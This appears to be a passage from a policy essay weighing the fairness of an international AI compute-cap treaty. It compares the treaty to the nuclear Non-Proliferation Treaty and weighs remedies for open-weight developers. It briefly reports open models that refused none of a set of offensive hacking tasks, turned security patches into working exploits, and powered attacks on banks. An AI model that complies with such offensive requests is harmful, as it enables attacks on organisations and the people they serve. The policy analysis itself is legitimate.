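The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a nuclear device before 1967. All other members had to renounce nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty affirmed their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed every member to negotiate on disarmament. India, which never joined, has called the arrangement nuclear apartheid, and many members complain that the nuclear powers never kept their commitments.

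A compute cap that exempts existing models creates a cutoff date. Companies that trained models above the cap before that date keep them, and everyone else is barred from doing the same. If the treaty also requires API-only access, everyone else can use those models only as customers of these companies, whose governments can interrupt the service.

The objection is stronger than the nuclear comparison suggests, because AI does not yet have a settled division like the nuclear one. Anyone with enough chips can download a model that is, by Raschka's measure, about three months behind the best closed one. Developers of open models have repeatedly caught up with earlier closed models, and a cap would stop them from doing so with new models trained above it. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, it would take more than five and a half years before a model trained with 10^24 FLOP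 could match one trained with 5 × 10^26, the compute used for Grok 4. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also restricts research into efficiency, so a lead that is now a few months could last for decades.

The comparison is also weak because an ordinary paying customer can get most of a model's economic value through an API, while a country without nuclear weapons benefits from another country's only if an ally promises to protect it. The United States makes that promise to Japan and South Korea. The complaint is therefore more about needing permission to use the technology than about being denied it.

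### The reply from security

People who favour stricter rules for open models answer that it is also unfair to apply the same rules to models that pose different risks. A developer that publishes weights gives up the controls that a closed provider keeps. If the treaty exempted open models out of fairness, the developers with the fewest controls would have the lightest duties.

Some evidence points to a difference in risk. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. The House chairmen, relying on public reports, say attackers breached several large South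 Korean financial institutions this autumn with a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

South Korea's banks did not choose to publish that model. Fairness has to extend beyond developers and their users to the people harmed by misuse, many of whom live in countries with no frontier laboratory and few security engineers. The countries that gain most from free weights may also be among the least able to defend themselves against misuse of those weights.

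This reply supports stricter rules for publishing dangerous weights, and those rules would have to apply to every developer, including Amazon and Moonshot. It gives much less support to the owners of closed models, because closed models broke into real organisations in 2026 while their own developers were running them, and a government can misuse a model without sharing it. The difference in risk may justify limiting who holds the weights, but it doesn't justify letting those holders alone decide who else gets service.

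### What the remedies would cost in safety

**Guaranteed hosted access** would address dependence most directly. States that host over-cap models would promise to let customers in every member country use them on the same terms as domestic customers. A government could still suspend a model for safety reasons, but it would have to suspend it for all customers and then restore access by need, using the same order for all of them. The staged return of Mythos to American organisations would have broken such a rule. The IAEA fuel bank is a useful precedent because its conditions of sale don't depend on the host country's relations with the buyer.

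A guarantee would reduce safety by making it harder for providers to cut off a suspicious customer abroad. It would also be only a promise while all the servers are in one country. Putting servers in other countries makes the guarantee more credible but creates more copies of the model to steal. For the most dangerous models, customers should probably accept the weaker guarantee.

**Shared custody** would give states without developers a share of the key to a sealed model, or seats on the panel that approves access. Seats seem more valuable, since a key to a sealed model gives no access to the models in daily use. States that badly want access might vote to unseal a model too early, and more officials would see test results that describe how to misuse it. Shared custody can't even out the burden between open and closed developers, because a model can't be sealed once its weights are public.

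**Exemptions for weaker models** would let developers publish the weights of models below some level of ability. Switzerland's Apertus could probably qualify. But if the treaty allowed anything no stronger than the best model already published, any mistaken or illegal release of a stronger model would raise the limit for everyone. The US weight controls of 2025 exempted published models, so they did nothing to prevent this. It would be safer to let developers publish a model only after defenders had used one of equal ability for a fixed period, say two years. Six months looks too short, given how slowly maintainers patched the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found.

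**Transition periods** would give open developers time to build a hosted business and their users time to switch. But they would also encourage developers to rush out releases while publishing remained legal, and nobody can undo a release. In 2026 a one-year transition would have allowed at least six major releases: GLM-5, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo. It would be better to stop new publication of over-cap weights on the day of signature and phase in the other duties. Richer members could compensate developers for part of their losses. They could also let Chinese companies rent chips in monitored data centers, which would remove much of the unequal burden on companies like Moonshot but put more computing power within reach of a state that later left the treaty.

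**Capability-based rules** would restrict a model for what it can do, regardless of its training compute, its nationality or its developer's business. They answer the fairness objection best, and both large powers have taken steps toward them. China's draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) finds that the draft also singles out the highest-ranked models. The ministry plans to remove technologies from the list as they become outdated.

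The drawback is that tests miss some abilities. Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones differ by months between public and private benchmarks, and people keep finding ways to get more out of old weights. A tester who wrongly passes a closed model can withdraw the approval, but published weights can't be recalled. Releasing weights should therefore require meeting a stricter standard than selling access, which brings back some of the inequality. Developers of open models could at least see which ability caused their model to fail, and a closed model with the same ability would also face restrictions.
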